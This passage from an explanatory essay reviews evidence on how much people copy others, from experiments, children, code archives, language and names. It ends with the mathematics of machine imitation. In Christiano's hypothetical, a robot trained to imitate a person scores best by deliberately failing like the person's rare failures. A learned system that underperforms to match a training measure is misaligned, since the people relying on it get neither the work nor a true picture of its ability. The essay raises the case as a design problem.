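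The results come from a regression that predicts log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of hunts on which someone copied. For British men in the first season, the log-odds were −1.83, so *p* = e^−1.83 / (1 + e^−1.83), or 14%, which is about four of 29 hunts. Being a student in mainland China adds 0.77 to the log-odds, which gives 26% for men there. Being a woman adds 0.36, which gives 19% in Britain and 33% in mainland China. In the second season, students who copied more scored higher in all four groups that took part, so most people would probably have gained by copying more often.

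In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) put people in online groups of up to ten for a quiz of 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On any question, players could press "Ask Someone Else" to use another player's answer. A score above 85% earned a $20 bonus. Of the 225 people who finished, 155 copied on fewer than ten questions, including 68 who never copied, and only 19 copied on more than half. In the second part of the quiz, the average copying rate was 9% in groups with no useful information about who was good at it, and 13.5% to 15% in groups that had some.

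In *When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task* (2025), Suganuma, Naito and colleagues in Tokyo gave 185 students a game with 30 options that paid different amounts. For the first 15 rounds, the students had to watch a demonstrator who had started earlier, and they received whatever the demonstrator earned. They could then continue this way for up to 45 more rounds or start choosing for themselves. Half or more started choosing as soon as they could, even though they could not go back to watching and the demonstrator knew more than they did. They then made poor use of what they had seen.

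Such results are typical of this kind of experiment. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed research that used five experimental tasks. They found that adults gave other people's information too little weight in 45 studies and too much in four.

### A third can be a lot or a little

| Experiment | What counted as copying | How much people copied | What would have worked best |
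|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle box, first attempt | doing an unnecessary step | 46% of such steps | none |
| Lines in Bern, without payment | giving the group's wrong answer | 33% of answers | none |
| Numbers of animals | moving towards another guess | 37% of the distance | 50% |
| Arrowheads, first season | taking over a whole design | 14% (British men) to 33% (mainland Chinese women) | usually more |
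| Quiz, second part | using another player's answer | 9% to 15% of questions | more, where scores were known |

The students in Bern gave the group's wrong answer a third of the time, and the Americans who estimated numbers of animals moved a little over a third of the way towards another person's guess. These measures differ, but neither shows people to be much more easily led than the other does. A third seems a lot when the right answer is in plain view, but rather little when the other person's guess is as good as one's own. So whether people are called conformists because of Asch's experiment or stubborn because of estimation tasks depends mostly on the standard the researchers chose.

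The situations still differed. Zoo visitors had no method of their own for opening a box they had never seen, and adding an extra tap or twist took only a moment. In the animal, arrowhead and quiz experiments, people usually had an answer before they saw anyone else's, so copying meant giving up their own.

An audience can also affect whether people copy. Asch's participants had worked out the correct answer themselves, but had to contradict a whole room to give it. *Neural substrates of norm compliance in perceptual decisions* shows how a norm can change the way people use the same information. Its 59 players judged patterns of dots, sometimes after seeing other people's answers, which were right more often than wrong. Seeing these answers raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the rules of the game favoured matching the others' answers, because players then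 also copied their mistakes.

Feedback may partly explain why people copied too little in the arrowhead task, since every hunt produced a score and seeing their own results made it easier to learn on their own. But people also under-used others' answers in the quiz and the estimation tasks, which gave no feedback until the end.

### Why people leave useful answers alone

In *The neural underpinnings of an optimal exploitation of social information under uncertainty*, Toelch, Bach and Dolan (2013) asked 29 players to find a location on a circle. When players combined the answers of two other people, one more accurate than the other, they weighted them almost perfectly. When they combined another person's answer with their own, most gave the other person's too little weight. A general inability to combine two sources of information therefore doesn't explain their error.

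People seem to know whom to copy. In the quiz, players who chose to copy and could see scores picked the highest scorer available 94% of the time. Their difficulty was in deciding to copy at all.

Distrust is a more promising explanation. Other people may be careless or dishonest, or their circumstances may differ, so a learner might treat second-hand information as a gamble. Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, tested this with 240 British adults in an online "Farming Game". Players first saw ten results for each of two crops with variable yields. Some planted the crops themselves, some watched the results of two other players, and some watched the same results beside pictures showing those players' wealth, from a basket to an industrial harvester. Everyone saw the same yields. The players then chose the crop they thought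 better and faced 20 choices between planting it and taking a guaranteed payment. If players distrusted second-hand information, those who had watched others should have taken the guaranteed payment more often than those who had planted the crops themselves.

Players who had only watched others took slightly fewer risks than those who had planted for themselves, and players who also saw signs of wealth took slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. This counts against a large effect of distrust but doesn't rule out a moderate one. The odds of choosing the risky crop could have been as much as 40% lower for players who only watched than for those who planted.

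The test also assumed that distrust would show up as caution because people who feel less sure of what they know take fewer risks. The Farming Game did not support this assumption, and if anything, players who felt more certain took fewer risks. The other farmers were anonymous names on a screen and may not have felt like people to the players. Players also could not choose between copying and exploring, so the game measured how people use information once they have it, not why they avoid getting it from others.

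Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests boredom as an alternative. In many earlier experiments, only people who explored got to play, while copiers pressed a button and watched. The Farming Game made exploring and copying equally entertaining, so its results are consistent with this idea but don't test it. Boredom could also explain why the students in Tokyo left so quickly, since watching someone else play 45 more rounds sounds tedious, though some may have left because they thought they had learned enough.

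Copying can also feel wrong. In a pilot version of the quiz, Brand and colleagues labelled the button with the word "copy", and hardly anyone used it. Players said it sounded like cheating on a test, so the researchers changed the label to "Ask Someone Else" for the final version. Copying rates were still low, so the word explains at most part of the players' reluctance.

Some of the reluctance may be closer to inattention than to judgement. Hofmans and van den Bos compared mathematical descriptions of how people revised their estimates. In the best one, people weighed the two estimates by how reliable each seemed in some rounds, and in others kept their own without considering the other person's. They kept their own less often when the other person claimed to be confident. Gradassi and colleagues found the most copying when participants were unsure and the other person was sure. In the animal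 task these participants reached 0.50, the halfway point, although nothing in the experiment showed that confident people were right.

Each of these explanations fits some experiments but not others. Morin and colleagues likewise find in their review that no single cause accounts for all of the under-use.

### Differences between people and places

People differ so much in how readily they copy that an average rate for a population can describe almost nobody in it. In the mushroom task, about half of the variation in how far people moved came from stable differences between individuals. In the American estimation tasks, a small group did most of the outright copying. In the quiz, one person copied on 96 of the 100 questions, while two of the three highest scorers never copied.

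Researchers have had little success in predicting who will copy. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly linked to conformity, with more open students conforming less. Which sex copies more varies with the task. Women copied more than men in the arrowhead task, but in the societies covered by *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, boys copied useless steps more than girls did.

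The clearest difference between cultures appeared in the arrowhead experiment. Students in Chao Zhou, a fairly traditional city in southern China, had about twice the odds of copying as British students. Students in Hong Kong, and students from Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou who had recently moved to Britain, copied about as much as the British. Mesoudi and colleagues conclude that habits of learning can change within a generation, probably through contact with Western culture. But they did not follow anyone over time, and students who leave a big city to study abroad may always have differed from students in Chao Zhou. The students' answers about how individualist or collectivist they were did not predict how much they copied.

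Culture seems to matter less for other kinds of copying. Genschow and colleagues expected automatic imitation to be stronger in collectivist countries but found no convincing sign of it, though they could not rule out a small difference. For Asch's task, Franzen and Mader cite error rates of 25% among Japanese men and 35% among students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, one below and one above their own Swiss figure. However, Bond and Smith's broader meta-analysis found more conformity in collectivist societies. Culture could plausibly affect how often people decide to copy a design without affecting how strongly they automatically imitate finger movements.

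Changing conditions affected the groups differently as well. In the third season of the arrowhead task, the best design changed three times without warning. Models of cultural evolution predict less copying then, because copied information goes out of date. The rate of copying stayed about the same in mainland China and rose in the other three groups, from roughly 17% to 24% among British students. This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the earlier players had faced the same changes on the same hunts. Their designs were no more out of date than the students' own, so copying one was reasonable when an arrowhead suddenly stopped working.

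### From the laboratory to daily life

Laboratory copying rates are most informative about what makes people copy more or less. Gradassi and colleagues compared rounds with confident and unconfident partners and kept the rest of the task the same, so they could tell how much the partner's confidence mattered. Confidence probably has a similar effect in a meeting or a shop, even if the size of the effect is different.

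The amount of copying in these experiments is much harder to generalize to ordinary life. Experimenters decide how often participants can copy, and in these studies they could do so on nearly every trial. Outside the laboratory, some people spend the day among colleagues doing the same job, while others work alone. The people available to copy in these experiments were also mostly strangers, whereas people ordinarily learn from friends, parents and teachers they have had years to evaluate.

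The experiments also count only the copying that happens after they begin. A quiz player who already knows the capital of a distant country and answers without asking anyone counts as an independent learner, though she almost certainly learned it from a teacher, a book or a map. Her measured copying rate could be zero even though she learned nearly all her geography from other people.

The rate of copying also depends on whether reusing a copied design counts as copying again. A student who copied a good arrowhead on the fourth hunt and kept it to the end of the season copied on 3% of the hunts where copying was allowed, but used someone else's design on 90% of all hunts.

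Cruz y Celis Peniche contrasts people's reluctance to copy in the laboratory with their apparent enthusiasm for copying outside it, citing athletes' underwear advertisements and the worldwide spread of small families. These examples show that people copy outside the laboratory, but not how often, so they can't be compared with laboratory rates. To measure how often, researchers need records of what people did in everyday life and what they had seen others do beforehand.

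## Records of what people do outside the laboratory

Few records of everyday life show both what people did and what they had seen others do. An observer watching a child can record both, but only for a few hours or for a narrow class of acts. Archives of computer code, names and games cover millions of acts but rarely show what people had seen others do.

### Watching children

For *It's not what you know it's who you know* (2003), the psychologists Rachel Barr and Harlene Hayne had 300 parents of children aged 12, 15 or 18 months keep a diary for a week of what their child imitated. The infants learned one or two new behaviours a day by imitation, according to Georgetown University's *Imitation Learning*. Usually nobody had prompted them.

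That is a lot of learning, but we can't work out what share of the children's learning it was without knowing how many new things they found out for themselves. Parents also don't see everything their child sees. They may mistake the child's own discovery for imitation, or not realise that the child is copying something seen at a neighbour's house. A child who learns to brush a doll's hair on Monday and does it every day that week has also learned only one new thing.

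Video can capture people repeating what they have seen others do. For *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months among the Aka, who hunt and gather in the forests of central Africa. They counted an imitation when an infant watched someone perform a skill, such as cutting with a knife, and did the same shortly afterwards. The 10.1 hours of video included about 2.5 imitations an hour, though three of the ten infants never imitated anyone.

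Teaching was much more common. Hewlett and Roulette counted 169 occasions when somebody changed what they were doing to help an infant learn, for example by pointing, demonstrating or handing over a digging stick. Nearly half of these episodes lasted less than three seconds. About 68% of the imitations were connected with teaching, so the infants usually weren't just copying whatever adults were doing. In an average hour, they spent 9.4 minutes practising skills in play and 3.8 minutes being taught. Most filming took place in the morning and late afternoon, when adults were relaxing in camp, which may have raised the amount of teaching. A civil war prevented the researchers from returning to film more infants.

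An infant who imitated 2.5 times an hour for twelve waking hours would imitate 30 times a day, compared with one or two in the parents' diaries. The diary figure covers only new behaviours, while the video count includes familiar ones, and the two groups of children may also have differed.

Older children seem to imitate less, or at least less visibly. In *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo*, Salali, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019) analysed 5.7 hours of video of 40 children, whose known ages ranged from 1 to 14. Of the 477 entries in their record of how the children were learning, 21 (4%) were imitation, all by the same four children. The rest were practice through play (283), practice (91), watching (55) and teaching (27). Children under four accounted for 86% of the imitation.

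But the play included boys pretending to hunt and groups of children performing the adults' forest spirit rituals. The children had presumably learned about both from other people. Counting all the play as imitation would raise the share from 4% to 64%, which is certainly too high, since some of it was just swinging or jumping on leaves. The true figure depends on how closely a pretend hunt must resemble a real one to count as a copy. The researchers also filmed when they could, not on a fixed schedule, so some children and activities appear far more than others.

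Children in such societies learn a great deal from one another. *Where innovations flourish* reports that among Hadza and BaYaka children aged 3 to 18, about 75% of the teaching observed was by one child to another, although adults were within sight or hearing more than half the time.

For *An Old Mechanism, Imitation, Geared for Socio-Material Knowing* (2020), Pinto, Cameron and Toselli filmed two Italian first graders, Sara and Martino, for ten hours each, at home and at school. They found 23 episodes of imitation in Sara's day and 30 in Martino's, an average of about 2.7 an hour. This is close to the rate for the Aka infants, but mostly by coincidence, because the Italian count covers all kinds of repeated movement, not just skills, and includes other people copying the child.

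Pinto and colleagues describe the eight episodes that involved objects. In two, the filmed child copied someone else, as when Martino dunked a cracker in water after seeing a schoolmate do it. In five, someone else copied the filmed child. For instance, two schoolmates started playing their shoelaces like strings because Sara had. In the last, Martino and a friend copied each other's football moves. If the other 45 episodes were similar, the filmed children imitated others much less often than 2.7 times an hour.

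But the researchers left out delayed imitation, because the video couldn't show what a child had seen last week. A first grader who holds a fork as her parents do, or forms a letter as the teacher showed her a month ago, isn't counted as imitating. This is a serious omission if we want to know how much of what a child does in a day originally came from other people.

### Contests in which everyone could see the code

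The most detailed record of adults copying comes from 19 online programming contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. Each lasted about a week and set a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so entries could nearly always be improved. People could enter as often as they liked. Once an entry was scored, everyone could see its score, code and author's username, and could use the code in their own next entry. The prizes were things like T-shirts, so people competed mainly for reputation.

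Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, analysed all 47,967 entries. They measured the similarity of two programs by doubling the number of shared lines and dividing by the total number of lines in both. Two 100-line programs that share 90 lines therefore have a similarity of 2 × 90 / 200 = 0.9.

Half of the entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the program that was leading when they were submitted. Only 26% were that similar to entries submitted after the leader, so contestants were mostly choosing the best program to copy, not just the latest. Every entry except the first in a contest contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and in only 3.8% of entries were at least half the lines new. Contestants submitted 21.7 million lines, of which 483,173 were distinct, so each distinct line appeared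 about 45 times on average. Some of this repetition was probably people reusing their own code, since a typical contest had about 120 participants and 2,400 entries, or 20 entries each.

Programs from the same contest could be similar without copying, because everyone was working on the same problem in the same programming language. The language can't explain much of the similarity, since entries from different contests shared only 8 lines on average, while entries from the same contest shared 200. The 13 later contests began with a period when people could see only their own entries, and programs from that period mostly had little in common. The problem alone evidently didn't lead people to write the same code, so the contests are much stronger evidence of copying than most records of everyday behaviour.

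Miu and colleagues call small changes to the leading program "tweaks" and entries with little similarity to it "leaps". There were two or three tweaks for every leap among all entries, and 16 for every leap among entries that took the lead, so a tweak was five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. Most leaps scored worse than the current leader, and some scored far worse.

But when a leap succeeded, it improved the score by about eleven times as much as a successful tweak, on average (0.0033 compared with 0.0003, on a scale that makes different contests comparable). Leaps made up about 6% of the changes of leader, or roughly one for every sixteen tweaks. Sixteen average tweaks add up to 0.0048 and one average leap adds 0.0033, so leaps accounted for roughly 40% of the total improvement. The gains from leaps varied enormously, so a few very successful ones may account for much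 of that 40%. A forecaster who always expected the next leading program to be a small change to the last one would usually be right, but would miss a large part of the improvement.

Leaps weren't entirely original either. Successful ones took code from three recent entries on average, compared with two for successful tweaks, and Miu and colleagues suggest that successful leaps often used old code for a new purpose. Over many rounds of copying, programs combined the work of many people. The average entry drew directly on about three earlier entries, but its lines went back to 49. The best program at the end of a contest scored about 40 times better than the first. Copying also reduced variety, because people settled on similar programs for long periods and may have neglected designs that could have become better.

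The contests were unusually favourable to copying, because the rules allowed it and anyone could see which program was best and paste it in a moment. Players in the quiz by Brand and colleagues copied far less, even when they could see who was doing well. Each result may be typical of how people act in those circumstances, and ordinary work can resemble either the contests or the quiz.

In a follow-up, *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2020) compared 1,964 contestants, 22% of whom took the lead at least once. Contestants rarely took the lead if they submitted only close copies of the leading program or only programs unlike it. The most successful contestants submitted both. A contestant's odds of ever leading were about 42% higher for each 0.1 increase in their entries' average similarity to the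 leading program, and about 48% higher for each 0.1 increase in the gap between their most and least similar entries.

Some of the apparent benefit of mixing copying with invention may be a benefit of persistence, because people who submit more entries have more chances to vary. The regression behind these odds doesn't adjust for the number of entries. Contestants who took the lead submitted ten times as many entries on average as those who never did, and the 30% of contestants who entered only once couldn't show any variation.

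The follow-up also found that people copied more from contestants who had led a different contest, even when the entry being copied didn't take the lead and after adjusting for its score. This effect of reputation would be hard to explain if everyone had arrived at similar code independently.

### Millions of identical files

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers a much larger record. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million projects and found only 85 million distinct ones, even after excluding forks, which are projects that start as an open copy of another. About 80% of the files could therefore be deleted without losing any content. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) gives a lower figure for the same study, almost 70%.

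Much of the duplication involved very little human decision. According to Lopes in *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, 262 million of the files were in JavaScript, a language for web pages, and 94% of those were copies of the other 6%. JavaScript programmers rely on ready-made packages, which they download with a tool called npm. Packages often need other packages, so a project can easily end up with dozens of them, and one had 1,261. *DéjàVu* found that only 6% of projects stored these downloads with their own code, but they accounted for almost 70% of the files.

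Until 2015, npm officially advised programmers to store packages this way. Two programmers who had never seen each other's work could have thousands of files in common because they had followed the same instructions. The share of duplicates was lower in other languages, at 73% for C++, 71% for Python and 40% for Java. Leaving out JavaScript reduces the overall figure from 80% to about 58%. The remaining duplicates include many files that software generates when someone starts a new project, and the whole corpus contains 2.2 million copies of an empty file.

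The GitHub figure is better evidence of how much people reuse than of how much they imitate. Programmers who use a package depend on other people's work, but they don't imitate those people by using it, just as a carpenter who buys a hammer doesn't imitate the person who made it.

Rousseau and colleagues studied a larger archive, with about 4 billion distinct files. In a random sample of a million, more than 100,000 each appeared in over 100 commits (saved versions of a project). But an unchanged file appears again in every later version, so this count includes files that programmers simply left alone. The number of original files in the archive also doubled about every 22 months over roughly two decades, so a high rate of duplication can accompany rapid growth in new work. If programmers wrote twice as many new files and downloaded three times as many packages, the share of new files would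 fall even though programmers had become more productive.

### Set phrases

The share of speech that counts as imitation can range from nearly all to nearly none, depending on the unit measured. People learn almost all their words from others, but most long sentences they say have probably never occurred before. Linguists who want a unit between words and sentences often study phrases.

Erman and Warren (2000), in *The Idiom Principle and the Open Choice Principle*, counted "prefabs", word combinations that native speakers prefer to alternatives that would make equally good sense. English speakers say "strong tea", for example, rather than "powerful tea". Prefabs made up about 59% of the spoken English in their sample and 52% of the written English. Pauline Foster (2001), in *Rules and Routines*, had native speakers mark the phrases that seemed ready-made to them. These phrases made up only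 about 32% of unplanned speech. The samples may account for part of the difference, but the two studies also used different tests of what makes a phrase fixed.

People learn nearly all set phrases from others, since hardly anyone would come up with "by and large" alone. But someone who has said a phrase for thirty years is also repeating herself, and she can use it to say something entirely new. An accountant who uses the stock phrase "I'm afraid there's been a mistake" may have just discovered a fraud that nobody else had noticed. Phrase counts are most useful for comparing texts counted by the same method, such as human writing and language model output.

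### Go openings and baby names

Records of the board game Go have an advantage over samples of speech because they show who played each move and when. A researcher can check whether a player took up an opening after others had started using it, or after winning with it. In *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath (2014) analysed 60 years of professional games this way. According to Miu and colleagues' summary of the results, how much players copied varied by individual and by country.

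The study doesn't report what percentage of Go moves are copies, and this would be difficult to calculate. Professionals study the same old games and often analyse positions together. If ten of them start playing an opening in the same month, they may be copying the first one to use it, or they may all have learned it at the same study session. Some may have worked out independently that it was good.

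Records of baby names cover nearly everybody. Hahn and Bentley (2003), in *Drift as a Mechanism for Cultural Change*, compared twentieth-century American names with a simple model in which most parents copy the name of a random recent baby and a few invent one. If 5% of recent babies are called Mary, a copying parent has a 5% chance of choosing Mary. No name in the model is better than any other, but luck still makes a few names very common while thousands remain rare, much as in the real data.

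The good fit means we don't need to suppose that popular names have some special appeal, but it doesn't show that most parents copy, because that is an assumption of the model. A similar pattern could also arise if parents' tastes varied in the right way or if many different influences averaged out.

More detailed data are also evidence against purely random copying. Newberry and Plotkin (2022), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, found that rare names tend to become more common and very common names tend to decline, so parents seem to avoid names that are too popular. A couple who reject Olivia because three children on their street already have the name are influenced by other people without imitating them, and a count of matching names would miss that influence.

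### People who repeat themselves

Some studies of how automatic daily life is measure habit, which is different from imitation. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, asked people to write down, about once an hour, what they were doing. About 43% of the actions were things they did almost every day, usually in the same place. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, sent prompts to 105 adults in Britain and Australia for a week. Participants reported that, of all their activities, they started about 65% out of habit and carried out 88% habitually.

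The higher figures come from a different definition. Wood and colleagues looked for frequent repetition in a stable setting, while Rebar and colleagues asked people how automatic their behaviour was. A driver may change gear without thinking in a city where she has never driven before, which would count only under the second definition.

Neither study measured how many of the habits began as imitation. The remaining 57% in the first study may not have been original either, since a person can copy somebody else's lunch order without doing so out of habit. Some actions are both habitual and imitated, so adding the two shares together would count those actions twice.

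### Why likeness does not prove copying

People in any group may behave alike because they influence one another, but also because they share a background or, like Weber's pedestrians in the rain, a situation. It is hard to tell from data on their behavior whether the group influences its members. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), by analogy with someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together and, not knowing how mirrors work, can't tell which one causes the other to move.

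More data of the same kind may not help, as a small example shows. Suppose we want to know whether people take up running because their neighbours run. In the first of two possible worlds, nobody copies, and each park in a town adds two runs a week to everyone's average. In the second, each park adds only one run, but people also add half of their neighbours' average, *m*. In a town with one park, *m* = 1 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2. With two parks, *m* = 2 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 4. The averages are also 2 and 4 in the first world. We could survey a thousand towns without finding out which world we lived in, even though neighbours' influence accounts for half of all running in the second.

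To tell the worlds apart, we need something that affects some people in a town and not others. We might give free running shoes to a few randomly chosen residents and see whether their neighbours started running more. The neighbours would run more only in the second world. The programming contests allowed a similar test, because the rules changed what people could see while the problem stayed the same.

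Imitation is even harder to identify among friends, because people tend to choose friends who are already like them, a tendency sociologists call homophily. In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) studied American teenagers with a method that researchers had used to argue that obesity spreads between friends. The results suggested that acne, headaches and height were contagious too. People can't grow taller by copying a tall friend, so the method was evidently detecting something other than influence. After the two adjusted for shared surroundings, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

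*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) estimated how much similarity between friends can be mistaken for influence. The study used data on 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging service, some of whom took up a new mobile application. People whose friends used the application were more likely to start using it, but they also differed in other ways from people without such friends and might have wanted it anyway.

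The researchers therefore matched each person who had a friend using the application with someone who had no such friend but had been about equally likely to have one, judging by their personal characteristics and online behaviour. They then compared how many people in each group started using it. Earlier methods had overestimated influence by 300% to 700%, so their estimates were four to eight times the corrected figure.

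Even the corrected number may be too high, because the researchers could match people only on characteristics they had data about. Two friends might both have seen the same advertisement, for example, or both started jobs that required the application. The correction applies to one product on one network, so it doesn't justify dividing every estimate of imitation by four or eight. Homophily must matter much less when people paste each other's code than when they choose similar phones.

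Measuring copying by similarity can also make it seem rarer than it is. Suppose a contestant understood the leading program and rewrote it with different variable names. Her program would work the same way, but the line-by-line comparison would find almost nothing in common, so her entry would look like a leap. Exact matching produces few false positives, but it misses most copying of ideas.

The shares in these records range from 4% to 80%, and averaging them would make no sense because they are shares of different things.

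| Record | Unit | Figure | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' diaries | new behaviour learned by imitation | 1 to 2 a day | parents decide what counts as a copy |
| Aka infants | skill copied soon after seeing it | about 2.5 an hour | only ten infants, mostly at leisure |
| BaYaka children | entry in a record of learning | 4% imitation | pretend play counts separately |
| Italian first graders | repeated movement | about 2.7 an hour | includes others copying the child, omits delayed copying |
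| Programming contests | whole program | 50% more than 0.9 similar to the leader | the rules made copying easy, and some code may be the contestant's own |
| GitHub | identical file | about 80% | automatic downloads and generated files |
| English speech and writing | text in set phrases | 32% to 59% | depends on what counts as a set phrase |
| Go openings | choice of opening | no overall share | professionals study the same games |
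| American baby names | first name | fits random copying, but gives no share | the model assumes copying |
| Hourly diaries of habit | action repeated almost daily, usually in one place | about 43% | counts repeating oneself, whatever the origin |
| Messaging application | decision to start using it | simpler methods overestimate influence 4 to 8 times | matching misses unrecorded similarities |

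## What mathematics says an imitator can and cannot capture

In principle, a machine trained on a record of what people did can reproduce the whole range of their behaviour, but only under conditions that real systems never fully meet. How an imitator goes wrong depends on which condition fails.

### The ideal imitator

Let P(x) be the share of people who take action x in some situation, and Q(x) the probability that the machine takes it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the people to the machine is

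D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible actions. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Since the average training loss differs from it only by a constant, the ideal imitator has Q = P. In the earlier example, where 60% of people answer "fine", 30% "not bad" and 10% "terrible", the machine that put 98% on "fine" has a divergence of a little over 0.95.

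If one person in ten thousand does something, an ideal imitator does it one time in ten thousand. To build one, developers need enough examples to reveal the frequencies, a model flexible enough to represent them, and a training method that finds the best settings. The examples must also include whatever people were responding to. If drivers brake for a traffic light that the camera doesn't show, the imitator will learn to brake about as often as people do, but at times unrelated to the light.

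Swapping the two distributions gives the divergence from the machine to the people, D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x) / P(x)], which averages over what the machine does. The two divergences can rank machines in opposite orders. A machine that always answers "fine" has an infinite human-to-machine divergence, because it gives zero probability to other answers people use, but its machine-to-human divergence is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, because people answer "fine" 60% of the time. A machine that copies people perfectly 99% of the time and says "purple" the other 1% has a human-to-machine divergence of only 0.01, but its machine-to-human divergence is infinite because nobody answers "purple". Ordinary training minimises the human-to-machine divergence, which penalises leaving out actions people take, whereas the machine-to-human divergence penalises making actions up.

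The infinite penalty applies only to a probability of exactly zero. If a machine gives a one-in-ten-thousand action a probability of one in a million, its divergence rises by less than 0.0004. An imitator can therefore neglect many rare actions and still have almost the lowest possible loss, although a perfect imitator must get them right.

### The robot that learns to fail

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano describes what can happen when a machine can't do what a person does. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

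The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a robot-to-human divergence of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. A robot that always stacks the blocks slowly, in ten seconds, has an infinite divergence because the person never takes ten seconds. Mixing the two doesn't help, because any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite. By this measure, the robot would imitate the person best by failing every time, which would also make it hardest to tell apart from the person.

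The usual training loss doesn't solve the problem. Both robots give zero probability to quick stacking, which is what the person usually does, so both have an infinite loss. In practice, models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the robot's model puts 0.1% on quick stacking. If it puts nearly all the rest on failing, the loss is about 6.56. If it puts 0.1% on failing and the rest on slow stacking, the loss is about 6.91. The robot that nearly always fails still has the lower loss.

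Failing scores best because it is the only part of the person's behaviour that the robot can match. These measures count a slow stack as no closer to a quick one than throwing the blocks across the room. As with measuring how much people copy, the result depends on the unit chosen. If the developers recorded only whether the blocks ended up stacked, a robot that stacked them slowly 95% of the time would match the person perfectly, though it would be emulating the person rather than imitating them. But someone has to decide that speed doesn't matter, and deciding which details matter is much harder for a piece of legal advice.

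An imitator can fall short of a person because of physical limits, too little capacity or too little data. A language model might face a similar problem if people did sums on scrap paper and recorded only the answers. If the model had to write out every step to get a sum right, it might match the record more closely by guessing, because the record leaves out the steps.

Christiano points out that we want the robot to do something the person never does. He suggests falling back on maximisation. Developers could infer what the person was trying to achieve and train the robot to achieve it, or they could ask a rater to score how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour and train it for high scores. A sensible rater would prefer a slow stack to a collapsed one. But Christiano also wants to avoid some of the problems of maximisation, so he thinks it is worth trying to repair imitation.

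A second Arbital essay, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, proposes that the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. An evaluator tries to tell the two apart while each tries to pass for the other, and the person must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, the person would slow down until taking ten seconds to stack the blocks looked normal, and the robot could then imitate that. The method works only if there is a way of doing the task that both can manage. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, it fails even though both can cross a room. According to Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, researchers already do something like this informally when they choose tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

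### When people keep inventing

A machine that could do everything in its data would still fail at a task that required something nobody had done before. How often such tasks arise depends on how inventive people are, so how much people copy affects what a machine can do. A process that the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 makes this relationship easy to calculate.

Simon wanted to explain why a few words are very common and most are rare. In his process, as *Re-inventing Willis* describes it, the next word in a text is new with probability *a* and otherwise repeats an earlier word, chosen in proportion to how often it has already occurred. *Memory-cognizant generalization to Simon's random-copying neutral model* (2021) treats the process as random copying with occasional innovation, much like the model of baby names. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant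 first-mover advantage* (2016) shows that whatever came first has an advantage on the order of 1/*a*, which is 20 if *a* is 0.05.

Suppose each human act has a probability a = 0.05 of being new, independently of the others. A pure repeater, which can do anything that has been done before and nothing else, would cover 95% of single acts. But a task of n steps contains nothing new with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, which for 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

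| Steps in the task | Nothing new if a = 0.05 | Nothing new if a = 0.01 | Nothing new if a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.004% | 37% |

These figures assume that each step is new or old independently of the others, which is unlikely. New steps probably bunch together, because someone trying an unfamiliar method has to improvise repeatedly. If 5% of the steps in a set of 100-step tasks are new, the repeater could do anywhere from none of the tasks, if each contains five new steps, to 95% of them, if all the new steps fall in 5% of the tasks. The share of new steps is therefore little help in estimating how many tasks the repeater could do unless we also know how those steps are distributed.

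The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because a task with a new step may not need one. A cook who runs out of cumin and tries something nobody has tried before could have made a good soup without doing so. The calculation is also too optimistic, because a repeater with every step in its repertoire may not choose the right step at the right time.

A system that generalises does more than repeat. Language models write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data by putting familiar pieces together. Their tokens come from a fixed list, so no token is ever new, but nearly every long paragraph is. The value of *a* therefore depends on the unit, and so does how much a given *a* would limit a machine that could recombine old steps but not invent new ones.

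The repeated acts in Simon's process include habits and coincidences as well as copies of other people, so 1 − a is also not the share of human action that is imitation.

### Estimating what the data leave out

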